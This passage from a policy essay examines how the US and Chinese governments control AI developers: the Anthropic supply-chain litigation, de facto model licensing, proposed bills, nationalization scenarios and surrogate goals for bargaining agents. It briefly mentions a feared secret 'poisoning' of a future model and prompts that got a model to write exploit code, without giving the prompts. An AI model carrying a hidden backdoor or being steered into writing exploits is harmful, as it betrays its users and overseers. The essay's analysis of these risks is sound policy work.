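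The Pentagon completed the paperwork afterwards. Michael wrote a four-page risk memorandum dated March 2, Hegseth signed the formal determination on March 3, and the chief information officer soon gave Pentagon offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products. Yet in a March 4 email about the latest contract draft, Michael told Amodei, "I think we are very close here."

The determination relied on two procurement laws, which Anthropic had to challenge in different courts. Lin struck down one designation in August. In September, a D.C. Circuit appeals panel upheld the other in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026).

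| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Enacted | 2011 | 2018 |
| Who can pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What the person might do | Sabotage, malicious functions or other acts that "subvert" a system | Sabotage, malicious functions, extracting data or other acts that "manipulate" a product |
| Court | U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit, which alone can review these actions |
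| Result for the designation | Struck down, August 27, 2026 | Upheld 2–1, September 25, 2026 |

Under either law, the secretary must find that the exclusion is necessary to protect national security and that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available.

The courts had already disagreed in the spring. Lin blocked the government's actions on March 26, but on April 8 the appeals court refused to pause the second designation. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* recounts that the appeals court weighed "financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage the military's AI supply during a war. According to MeriTalk, the result was that Anthropic could not work on Pentagon contracts but could keep working with other agencies, and defense contractors could use Claude outside their Pentagon work.

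### Judge Lin's ruling on retaliation

Lin held that the government had punished Anthropic for criticizing it in public, in violation of the First Amendment. The strongest evidence was Michael's memorandum, in which he wrote that the risk from Anthropic had grown partly because the company was acting in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press." Hegseth had also attacked the company's "sanctimonious rhetoric" in his announcement. Once Anthropic had shown that its speech was a substantial motive, the government had to prove that it would have done the same to a company that refused quietly, and Lin found that it had not proved this.

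She also found that the government's security argument had changed during the lawsuit. Michael first warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or alter its behavior during an operation. Anthropic presented evidence, which the government did not rebut, that a deployed model is static and that the company cannot access it, change it or shut it down. The government then argued instead that Anthropic might secretly "poison" a future version. But the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new version before they approve it, and the government offered no evidence that these tests would miss sabotage. It also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, which left only its lack of trust in the company.

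Lin thought the threat to use the Defense Production Act undercut the designation, because it implied that Anthropic was essential to national security three days before Hegseth called the company a danger. The two positions are not strictly contradictory, since a supplier's refusal is most dangerous when the buyer can't do without that supplier. But using the Act would have kept Anthropic's staff working on the military's model, which is hard to reconcile with a real fear that they would sabotage it.

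Lin also held that Anthropic did not fit the 2011 law's definition, which is aimed at covert acts by adversaries rather than open disagreement over a contract. The company had not received proper notice, and nothing in the record showed that officials had considered milder measures. Her ruling still allowed the Pentagon to stop buying from Anthropic by ordinary means.

### Judge Katsas on a supplier's influence over its model

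In the appeals court, Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, began with how Anthropic shapes Claude's behavior. The company had said that it builds safety into the model, for example by preventing it from helping to make biological weapons. It also trains Claude on a "constitution," a set of written principles meant to give the model a stable character and values. Katsas counted this training among the restrictions Anthropic places on Claude, and wrote that such restrictions had more than once stopped the model from doing what government users asked. The clearest example in Lin's account is milder than his description suggests. The commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic worked to fix the problem.

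Katsas then interpreted the 2018 law, reading "manipulate" as "to skillfully arrange, operate, or control" and "deny" as "to decline to grant or allow," according to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). Neither definition requires a bad motive. CCIA, a technology trade association that backed Anthropic in the case, quotes the conclusion that the test is "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it." A company that trains a model to withhold some functions can therefore be a supply-chain risk even if it means well and hides nothing.

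Anthropic's inability to access a deployed model did not help its case, because the military will need newer versions and Anthropic will decide how to train them. Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber," as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). At the hearing in May, he had likewise said that AI in three months would be "totally different from the AI of today," according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

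This is the most important part of the ruling for developers' leverage, because it treats a developer's ordinary control over its next model as a source of risk. Research on training gives the concern some support. In the shipping experiment described earlier, a model kept endorsing its charter in conversation after it had largely stopped following it, so a buyer's tests could miss a change in behavior. But every AI company trains its next model, so the argument would apply equally to OpenAI or Google. Anthropic differed mainly in that it had refused a contract term and might enforce its limits.

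Katsas also accepted Hegseth's choice to make a "clean break" instead of examining every contractor's use of Claude. He agreed that Anthropic's advocacy was protected speech but found that it had not caused the exclusion. Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reprints his argument, which relies on the timeline. Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety since its founding, yet the Pentagon gave it a contract and tried to expand the relationship. The Pentagon kept negotiating even after Amodei published a long essay in January calling for limits on AI weapons, and it acted only when he rejected the contract term.

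### Judge Henderson's dissent

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who had called the designation "a spectacular overreach" at the hearing, thought the majority had taken the verb "manipulate" out of context. In the 2018 law, it ends a list that includes "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function." She concluded that the verb covers only similar conduct, meaning "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means." Anthropic had stated its limits openly in a contract.

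She also objected that whoever replaced Anthropic would face the same choice: "Agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat." She did not decide the free speech claim because, in her view, no law authorized the exclusion.

Under the majority's reading, the secretary must still find that an exclusion is necessary and that no milder measure would work. But these limits are weak if judges defer to the secretary on both questions. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticizes the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words indicate that it had different threats in mind.

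### Why the courts disagreed, and where the case stands

The wording of the two laws explains part of the difference. A company in an open contract dispute fits the description of "any person" who may "manipulate" a product more easily than that of "an adversary" who may "subvert" it. Katsas wrote that he had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition.

It does not explain their disagreement about retaliation. On that question, Katsas required Anthropic to prove that its speech caused the exclusion, while Lin required the government to prove that it would have acted the same way without that speech. The evidence can't easily show whether the government was reacting to Amodei's refusal of the term or to his criticism of it, because he did both in the same public statement. Lin was also judging actions that Katsas was not, including Trump's order to every agency and Hegseth's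 boycott, neither of which looks much like an ordinary decision about suppliers.

On October 13, Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argues that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The request was still pending on November 20, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) that the full court would probably take the case. Morse cites three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings that had favored the executive, a suggestive but small sample. Until the court acts, the designation under the 2018 law stands.

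### Who should decide

The government's best argument is that democracy requires decisions about the conduct of war to stay with officials who answer to the president and the public. The America First Policy Institute (AFPI), a think tank, makes this argument in the only brief filed on the government's side in the appeals court. A vendor that can withhold or alter a critical technology creates a risk even if it doesn't intend sabotage. If an elected government lawfully decides that its air defenses may fire without human approval, and a software company's chief executive can overrule that decision, voters have no way to remove the executive. Michael also said Anthropic's leaders had told him the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time for an exception to its limits, which no commander would want to do during a missile attack.

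Anthropic's best argument is that a company may decline to sell its product for a use it considers unsafe or wrong. Anthropic knows better than its customers how its models fail. A pump maker that thinks its pump will burst at high pressure may refuse to sell it for that purpose, and the customer can buy another pump. Amodei accepted that the military, not private companies, makes military decisions, and he repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. Requiring only that a use be lawful is also a weak safeguard where legislators have not caught up with the technology. Hegseth had written the demand into a memorandum, and Congress had not voted to require AI companies to support autonomous weapons.

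These arguments conflict less than the dispute suggests. The first supports the Pentagon's right to insist on its terms and buy elsewhere, and the second supports Anthropic's right not to sell. Neither justifies barring a boot maker from using Claude. They conflict directly only when the military needs the technology and no one else can supply it, because refusing to sell then amounts to a veto over policy. Anthropic was briefly close to that position, because until February its model was the only one of its kind on the classified networks.

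### What refusal cost, and how easily the government could switch

Anthropic told the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California that the full set of measures would cut its revenue from defense contractors and related clients by 50 to 100 percent and cost it billions of dollars in 2026. More than a hundred business customers told the company they were worried about being associated with it. One partner with a contract worth millions of dollars a year switched from Claude to a rival's model in its work for the Food and Drug Administration, a civilian agency.

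Much of the feared loss had only been forecast, and Lin's injunction came within a month. The government cited reports that Anthropic's revenue had grown in the spring, but Lin gave this little weight because the injunction was by then protecting the company. The appeals court's ruling brought back some of the pressure. Lawyers at Blank Rome suggest in Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors* that contractors consider whether to eliminate Anthropic's products entirely, a step that goes further than the ruling requires. A large company with many other customers can survive this, but a smaller developer that depended on government work might not last long enough to win in court.

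The government could replace Anthropic, but not immediately. OpenAI agreed to terms within hours of the February announcement, and by May eight companies had agreements for the classified networks. But the Pentagon still wanted Claude for up to six more months, and US forces reportedly used it in the war with Iran after Hegseth banned it. So one developer's refusal could cause delay and embarrassment but could not keep the military from getting AI on the terms it wanted. The leading developers did not all refuse together, which would have been much harder to get around.

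### Support from rivals' staff, and the government's continued interest

The appeals court listed fifteen briefs supporting Anthropic and one supporting the government. Anthropic's supporters included retired senior officers, former judges, civil liberties organizations and Catholic theologians. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed one of the fifteen briefs. In Lin's court, 38 people working at major AI companies warned that the government's actions would "chill open deliberation" among those who best understand the technology's dangers.

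This shows that some engineers will publicly defend a competitor, which could matter if they also object to such work inside their own companies. But they signed in a personal capacity, while their employers took Pentagon contracts. None of the other companies with 2025 agreements appears under its own name among the fifteen. The trade associations, whose members sell to the government, had a narrower concern, which was to keep the rules for contractors predictable. They told Lin about terminated contracts and frozen partnerships, and feared the government could treat their members the same way without findings or process. A company could share that concern while thinking Anthropic's two limits were a mistake.

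The government kept dealing with Anthropic. In April, the company announced Mythos, a new model offered for defensive cybersecurity. Ten days later, Amodei and senior White House officials discussed ways to collaborate. According to news reports cited in Lin's order, the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun deploying Mythos. Lin saw this as evidence that officials did not really fear sabotage.

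It also suggests that a developer with an unusually capable model can refuse one government demand and still be useful enough for the government to keep talking to it. But defending software involves neither weapons nor surveillance, the two issues in dispute, so officials could accept Anthropic's help there without conceding on either. Anthropic would also have less bargaining power once rivals had a comparable model.

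### What the dispute leaves unknown about bargaining

Both of Anthropic's limits restricted how Claude could be used. Nobody in the litigation argued about how Claude should respond to an ultimatum, when it should make a commitment or how it should divide the gains from a deal. Hegseth's reaction to a ban on autonomous weapons is therefore weak evidence of how he would react to an agent trained to look for settlements. He might see such an agent as a better negotiator. It is just as uncertain whether Anthropic, or any other company, would accept similar losses to protect a bargaining feature that few of its users or employees would miss.

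The majority's reasoning could still apply to such a feature. If a developer trains a military agent to check with its commanders before it threatens an opponent, the developer has "manipulated" the agent in Katsas's sense, and an agent that declines to send an unapproved ultimatum arguably "denies" a function. A secretary who disliked the delay could call it a risk. A feature that only changes how well an agent finds a deal fits the definition less clearly, but the 2018 law also covers conduct that would "otherwise manipulate" how a product operates. No court has considered either case, and a secretary would have to explain why removing the feature, or buying a different agent, was not enough.

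A feature may not last long even if the Pentagon accepts it in a contract. The two bans that led to the designations had been in the terms for Claude's military use for about two years, and officials had praised the model throughout that time.

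## How far governments are likely to take control of AI development

*The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) reports that by October 2026 the US government was running a "de facto" licensing system for AI models. Officially, its review of new models is voluntary. The government has not published the rules, so outsiders don't know which models they cover, who has read them, or whether a participating company may still share a model with other governments.

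If Conner is right, within a few months the government went from buying AI to deciding when companies may release it. That is still far short of deciding how AI agents bargain, since the government can delay a model's release without choosing how the model behaves.

### Six forms of control

Purchasing gives a government a say over the versions it buys. Pre-release review lets it test a model before the public gets it. Under de facto licensing, a company can't release a model without official consent, even if no statute requires it. A shareholding makes the state a part-owner. A favored national company depends on the state for contracts, chips or protection from rivals. In a government-led project, the state directs the work, though private contractors may still employ the engineers.

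| Form of control | Who chooses training goals | Who shapes bargaining behavior | Who sets deployment rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchasing | Company | Company, unless the contract asks for something else | Government for its own uses, company for the rest |
| Pre-release review | Company | Company | Company, after government tests |
| Licensing in practice | Company | Company, unless approval depends on it | Government decides when and to whom a model goes |
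| Shareholding | Company, subject to any veto the shares carry | Company | Company, subject to any veto |
| Favored national company | Company and government together | Company engineers, with the state as main customer | Mostly government |
| Government-led project | Government | Government, or contractors on its instructions | Government |

The ranking is rough, since a small stake without voting rights gives a government less control than a license does. Governments can also combine several forms of control, as the US government did in 2026.

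### The June order on early access

President Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* on June 2, 2026, two months after Anthropic announced Mythos, a model whose hacking abilities alarmed officials. Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses a classified benchmark of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models." Developers can then give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before any "trusted partners" get them, and officials help choose those partners. The order expressly does not create any mandatory licensing requirement.

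Opinions differed on how much the executive order would change. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* said it mostly extended existing practice, because Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic had already agreed to let the Commerce Department test their models before release. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* argued that a government benchmark for dangerous models laid the groundwork for a mandatory system. The law firm Wilson Sonsini pointed out that an intelligence agency, not a civilian regulator, chooses the models, so the process will probably stay classified.

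The benchmark does not measure bargaining. An agent that bluffed in every negotiation and carried out every threat would not be a covered model if it was poor at hacking. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the order as part of a shift in federal policy from AI safety, such as building human values into models, to AI security, such as protecting them from cyberattacks. This focus on security leaves bargaining behavior to the companies, but it also makes government testers unlikely to notice a dangerous negotiator.

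### How review turned into licensing

Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The two models share an underlying model, but Fable has strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos has fewer and went only to selected cybersecurity partners. The controls barred foreign nationals from using either, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models for everyone.

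Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives the company's account. Amazon researchers had found prompts that got Fable to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code to exploit one. Anthropic found that several weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could write the same exploit. It nevertheless worked with the government to train a new classifier, which blocks the technique in more than 99 percent of cases but also interrupts harmless coding work more often. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable returned the next day.

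Officials had used their control over a model's release to change how a commercial product behaves. The change was to a filter, not the model's weights, so Fable presumably bargains as it did before. But a company whose main product is offline has little time to argue, even over a flaw it considers minor. Officials could apply the same pressure if they wanted an agent to stop checking with its users before making a threat.

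Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said Anthropic would look for and fix security risks, help develop standards for future models and report malicious activity, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Anthropic itself offered the government earlier access to its models and safeguards, staff to work on shared priorities, and computing power for government research. This joint work could let each side influence the other, because Anthropic's engineers will be explaining to officials what a safe model looks like.

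In late June, the White House asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) described this as the first request of its kind before a launch. About 20 companies got the preview on June 26. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that the government had approved them, whereas OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* says only that the company had told the government about their participation. OpenAI added that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default." It released the model broadly on July 9, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026), a day after news that the administration had given its approval.

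Conner made the case that this was licensing in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. No single step created a licensing regime, Conner argued, but OpenAI had just seen the government take Anthropic's models off the market, so its consent was hardly free. Critics elsewhere on the political spectrum agreed. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) called the program involuntary preapproval, and Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called it the worst kind of licensing because it was arbitrary and came after the release.

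"Licensing in practice" fairly describes what happened in June and July, but it is harder to say whether it fits later releases. The administration finalized its framework in August but did not publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. A coalition of left- and right-wing groups wants it published, and large companies have read it while most open-source developers have not, according to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026). *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reports that Democrats in Congress were still asking about it in October. Conner worries that officials could secretly make a release depend on what a model may say. Nothing public suggests that the framework covers bargaining, but outsiders cannot rule it out.

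### Does the government have the legal power?

The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that the legal basis for the June controls is weak. Commerce relied partly on a rule about military-intelligence uses in certain countries, including Russia and China, but applied it to foreign nationals from everywhere. Commerce also had to treat using a model as exporting it. Export rules restrict the "release" of technology to a foreigner, which usually means handing over something like source code, but someone who types a question to Fable never sees its code or weights. Regulators have also long treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

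The government could reply that a rival can copy much of a model's ability by training on its answers. The essay compares this to reconstructing source code from a finished program, which is also possible but difficult. Yet the rules do not count giving a foreigner the finished program as a release. The company Legion Legaltech challenged the controls in court on June 23.

An openly mandatory permit system would need a statute. Without one, courts would probably block any permit requirement, according to an analysis in Just Security. The constitutional limits on such a statute are unsettled. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) finds it unclear whether weights count as protected speech, and recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing system regardless. *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* (Thorlin, 2026) concludes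 that recent rulings leave the federal government little room to regulate models whose weights anyone can download.

These limits restrain formal rules more than informal pressure. Anthropic got its models back in 19 days by negotiating, and a lawsuit would probably have taken longer. As long as companies prefer to settle quickly, the government can get most of the benefits of licensing without a court deciding whether it is legal.

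### The bills in Congress

Congress could give the system a firmer legal basis. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) compares three major proposals, none of which had become law by December 4. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to evaluate models and block dangerous ones.

- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards.
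- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government limit how fast models' capabilities grow.

Another draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would require transparency, independent audits and security tests, according to Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*.

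The MONITOR Act would write into law the licensing that already exists in practice. The SAFE AI Act would come closest to the training process, because it would place evaluators inside companies and limit what companies may build. Even under that act, a company would choose how its agents divide the gains from a deal.

A public regulator would also give people who want to reduce conflict between AI systems an opportunity, because it could add a bargaining test to its evaluations and hold all developers to the same standard. But the regulator could use the same power to demand bad bargaining behavior. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, warned that any regulatory choke point "will inevitably become a tool of political power" for later administrations.

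### Government stakes and soft nationalization

Calls for public ownership, like the one by Schneier and Sanders, come from several political camps. The R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence*, which opposes all such plans, attributes these calls to progressives, conservative populists, national security hawks and AI companies. It distinguishes "hard" nationalization, meaning outright ownership, from "soft" versions such as equity stakes and wealth-sharing partnerships.

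How much control a government gains by buying a stake in a company depends on the rights attached to the stake. In August 2025, the US government took about 10 percent of the chipmaker Intel for $8.9 billion, but it got no board seat and agreed to vote with the board on most matters. Two months earlier, it had taken a single "golden share" in US Steel, which lets the president veto decisions such as moving the headquarters abroad. If the government took a stake in an AI company on terms like Intel's, the company would train its models much as before. A golden share could let the government veto the release of weights, the sale of the company or, in theory, changes to a model's written principles.

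A stake in the company would also give the government a financial interest in its sales. This could make officials slower to block a profitable model and less sympathetic to designing models to bargain in a way that customers consider too soft.

Soft nationalization means growing state control through contracts, review, licensing or shareholdings, without a takeover. People who expect it argue that a government mainly wants control over particular things, such as who can use a model for hacking or whether China can steal it, and can get that control without owning a company. They expect a government to start with the mildest tool that works and take ownership only as a last resort. Axios' *AI+ Government* calls the result so far a "shadow AI policy," a series of interventions in individual companies without clear rules.

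The events of 2026 fit this forecast well. The government got two models taken off the market and a third held back without buying shares in any company. However, the term is so broad that the forecast is hard to prove wrong. It could also cover drug companies and airlines, which few people would call nationalized, because they too need official approval for what they sell.

### A favored company

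The US government has not chosen a national champion in AI, and the Pentagon has spread its classified agreements across eight companies.

A government could still end up favoring one developer through decisions that look routine. Conner warns that under secret rules, a president could hold back one company's model and approve a competitor's, perhaps one in which the president's family had invested. Officials could also favor a developer by giving it priority for scarce chips or electricity.

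The favored company's engineers would still design its agents, and outsiders would have only one company to persuade. But the company would have trouble refusing the government anything, because it would lack the many other customers that Anthropic had.

### The forecast of a government project

In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner predicted much greater government control. He expected frightening demonstrations, such as an AI system hacking critical infrastructure by itself, to change opinion in Washington around 2026 or 2027. Congress would then spend trillions of dollars on chips and power, the leading laboratories would "voluntarily" merge, and a few hundred core researchers would move to a secure site. He compared this with nuclear weapons, for which private companies make components but never hold a finished bomb. He expected companies to have a much larger role in the AI project,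 perhaps through a joint venture between the government, the laboratories and cloud companies.

Mythos frightened officials in April 2026, roughly when Aschenbrenner expected such an alarm, and within ten weeks they were withdrawing models from the market. The merger he forecast had not happened by December 2026. The leading developers were still separate companies in fierce competition, and the government had used its new influence to delay their products, not to merge the companies. His forecast runs to 2028, so it could still prove right, but the government's first response to a real scare was a much weaker form of control than a merger.

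In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to develop artificial general intelligence. *America's Superintelligence Project* cites this as a sign of growing demand for government involvement. Under the proposal, which was milder than its name suggests, Congress would have funded long-term contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-center companies, and the Pentagon would have given their supplies its highest priority rating. The companies would have kept their engineers and probably most design decisions, though the government could have written goals into the contracts. Congress has not created the program.

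A government project could also shut out private developers without buying them. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests the government could use the Defense Production Act to claim so much computing power that nobody else could train a frontier model. Companies would have the same owners and keep their older products, but they would lose control over the next generation of agents.

*An AI Manhattan Project Is Not Inevitable* objects that governments remain ordinary customers for most technologies that matter in war. Armies depend on electricity, steel, explosives and computers, and mostly buy them from private firms. Aschenbrenner, however, thinks superintelligence will be more like a nuclear weapon than the internet. Models useful in thousands of offices resemble electricity more than bombs, but a model that could disable an enemy's air defenses overnight would be closer to a bomb.

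*Against Aschenbrenner* makes a different criticism, that his forecast helps bring about what it predicts. If enough officials believe a national race is inevitable, they will start one. This is a reason to be careful about treating a government project as settled, but it doesn't show that the project is unlikely, because a forecast becomes more accurate if it persuades the people in charge.

### Why the Genesis Mission is not a takeover

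The closest thing to a government AI project in the United States is the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched by executive order in November 2025. The order compares its urgency with that of the Manhattan Project. The Department of Energy is to connect its national laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data in a single platform. Researchers will use the platform to train AI models for science and to run agents that test hypotheses and automate experiments, in subjects including nuclear energy, new materials, biotechnology and semiconductors.

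The order does not give the department ownership of AI companies or power over how they train or release their commercial models. In December 2025, the department announced agreements with 24 organizations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which take part as partners and suppliers. Using a model to predict how an alloy behaves under radiation also doesn't involve making threats.

The mission could still make a later project easier, because it gives the government experience running large AI systems and the department running it also maintains the country's nuclear weapons. If the government began training general-purpose models as capable as the best commercial ones, it would be a frontier developer. Private developers would still control their own agents unless the government also restricted those developers.

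### What stands in the way

A full takeover would be extremely expensive. A share sale in October 2025 valued OpenAI at $500 billion, and at that price a 10% stake like the one the government took in Intel would have cost about $50 billion. Google's AI laboratory is part of a company worth trillions, and separating it from the search and cloud businesses that use its models would be very difficult. The Constitution requires the government to pay fair compensation for property it takes. The government would need Congress to provide the money, and probably to pass a statute authorizing the takeover. In 1952, during the Korean War, the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills without authority from Congress.

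Cost is much less of an obstacle to the middle forms of control. The export-control letter to Anthropic cost the government almost nothing, and a golden share can be nearly free if the company needs official approval for something else.

Staff could also resist. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to move to Microsoft, and Altman returned within days. The threat worked because Microsoft was ready to hire them all. Under a single national project, an unhappy researcher might have no other American laboratory to join. Security rules could also exclude many foreign researchers, which would slow the work.

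This obstacle will probably shrink as AI systems do more of the research themselves. Aschenbrenner expects AI to have automated most laboratory jobs by the time superintelligence arrives. A government that waited until then could take over a laboratory without persuading many people to stay, and staff could no longer protect a design they cared about by threatening to leave.

Political opposition is broad but divided. R Street opposes government control on principle, while Conner accepts that a president may sometimes need to restrict a model temporarily and wants disclosure, court review and a possible congressional override. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reports that in August, lawmakers criticized the administration's "ad-hoc" strategy while companies worked with the White House on secret safety measures. Many of these critics want clearer rules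 rather than weaker ones. If they succeed, licensing could become permanent and a government takeover less likely.

De facto licensing therefore seems the most likely form of US government control over the next few years, possibly with government stakes in a few AI companies. The government would probably favor one company or lead its own project only after a shock that licensing could not deal with, such as a foreign state stealing a leading model's weights, a catastrophic accident, or a war.

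### State influence over Chinese developers

Even if American developers were completely independent of their government, that would protect only one side of a dispute between an American and a Chinese AI agent. The Cairo Review says both governments are increasing their oversight, and predicts that any move to full control will depend on how dangerous each government thinks AI is and on sudden advances in the technology.

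China had licensing well before the United States. Its *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, which took effect in August 2023, require content to reflect "core socialist values." Companies whose public services could influence opinion must also pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. Under a technical standard from February 2024, a model must refuse at least 95 percent of a set of forbidden questions and may refuse no more than 5 percent of a set of questions it is supposed to answer.

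The Chinese state already regulates one part of agent design, the refusal rate, more precisely than any of the published American contracts do. But its rules concern politics and public order, not how an agent should respond to an ultimatum. They apply only to services for the public in mainland China, so they do not cover a company's research models or military versions of its models.

The Chinese state has other kinds of influence over AI developers. In 2021, a state-backed entity bought 1 percent of a key subsidiary of ByteDance, which now makes the Doubao models, and gained one of the subsidiary's three board seats. The 2017 National Intelligence Law requires companies and citizens to assist with intelligence work. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that the authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs to avoid traveling to the United States. This makes it harder for them to meet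 foreign researchers to discuss conflict between AI systems.

China does not run AI development as a single government project. In 2017, its science ministry named Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent and the speech-technology company iFlytek as a national AI team. DeepSeek and Moonshot, two of today's leading Chinese developers, were founded in 2023, and DeepSeek grew out of a private hedge fund. Naming a national team did not prevent newcomers from catching up, so engineers at private companies probably still decide most of how Chinese models bargain.

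These engineers may have even less control over military use than their American counterparts. DeepSeek and Moonshot publish the weights of their main models, so the Chinese armed forces can retrain them without asking the companies. Reuters reported in October 2025 that about a dozen Chinese military procurement notices from that year mentioned DeepSeek. A developer that publishes its weights can influence an army, Chinese or foreign, only through how the model behaves when the army downloads it.

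An agreement between developers in two countries becomes more fragile if either government takes control. Suppose, for illustration, that an American developer and a Chinese one agree on a common bargaining procedure, and that each has a 70 percent chance of keeping it in the agents its government uses. If the two chances are independent, the chance that both keep it is 49 percent. They probably aren't independent, since each government watches the other and might take over its own country's laboratories if the other did so first.

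### When developers would lose their influence

Government purchasing, review and minority stakes constrain developers but still let them choose the training goals and refuse, at some loss to themselves, to build a particular version. Licensing also leaves those choices to developers as long as officials care mainly about hacking and other dangerous abilities. If approval came to depend on how an agent negotiates, licensing would remove developers' influence over bargaining, because they couldn't release or sell a model without approval.

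A favored company would keep its technical influence but lose most of its ability to refuse government demands. Only a government-led project would formally let the state choose the training goals, and even then the company's former engineers might make many of the detailed decisions. Outside researchers' influence on companies would matter least if such a project also trained its own models from scratch, because the behaviors of commercial models would not carry over.

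Some events would show that control was moving up the scale.

| Move | What would show it |
|---|---|
| From purchasing to review | Agencies get models before release (this has happened) |
| From review to licensing | Officials refuse a release outright, or Congress passes a law requiring approval |
| From licensing to shareholding | The government takes voting shares, a board seat or a golden share in a frontier developer |
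| From shareholding to a favored company | One developer gets exclusive classified work or first claim on chips, or officials repeatedly hold back its rivals |
| From a favored company to a government-led project | Congress funds a frontier training run, core researchers need clearances, or the government bans large private runs |

A smaller sign of government control could matter sooner for bargaining than any of these. If officials began testing how models negotiate, or made a release subject to a condition about threats or commitments, the state would have a role in designing agents without any change in ownership. If the framework were secret, the public might learn of such a condition only from a leak.

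The steps don't have to come in order. If a model were stolen, the United States could go from licensing straight to a government-led project within months. Governments can also loosen control, as the Commerce Department did when it lifted its restrictions on Fable, although Anthropic kept the new classifier and the promises it had made to get the model back.

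## Whether security establishments would want AI agents designed to avoid conflict

A government that controls how its AI agents bargain must still decide what approach it wants them to take, and some ways of avoiding conflict would require a defense ministry to give up much less than others. A self-protecting design reduces what its owner loses when bargaining fails and leaves the owner free to pursue the same aims. A self-restraining design takes away options the owner might want to use against a rival, such as making threats or escalating. Surrogate goals are a good test case because they are meant to protect their owner without making the other side worse off, so a ministry that rejected them would be unlikely to accept a design that required a real sacrifice.

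### How a surrogate goal works

A surrogate goal redirects threats toward something the agent's owner does not care about. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché et al., 2026) gives the example of a rival who threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking a business unless its owner leaves a local market. The owner can instruct the AI agent handling the dispute to care as much about the rival burning $100 as about the advertisements. The rival can then threaten to burn the money instead, with the same chance of getting its way. If the agent refuses and the rival burns the money, the business is unharmed.

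Suppose a state's agent faces a demand for an asset worth 60 and concedes with probability 0.8. If it refuses, the threatener destroys a port, losing drones worth 10 and doing 100 in harm to the target. If the agent has a surrogate goal, the threatener can instead threaten to scuttle the same drones at sea, and the agent concedes just as often.

| | Threat to destroy the port | Threat to scuttle the drones |
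|---|---|---|
| Target expects | 0.8 × (−60) + 0.2 × (−100) = −68 | 0.8 × (−60) = −48 |
| Threatener expects | 0.8 × 60 − 0.2 × 10 = 46 | 0.8 × 60 − 0.2 × 10 = 46 |

The target is better off by 20, and the threatener is no worse off. A surrogate goal removes the damage when a threat fails, but it does not make threats less likely to succeed, so the target still loses the asset four times in five.

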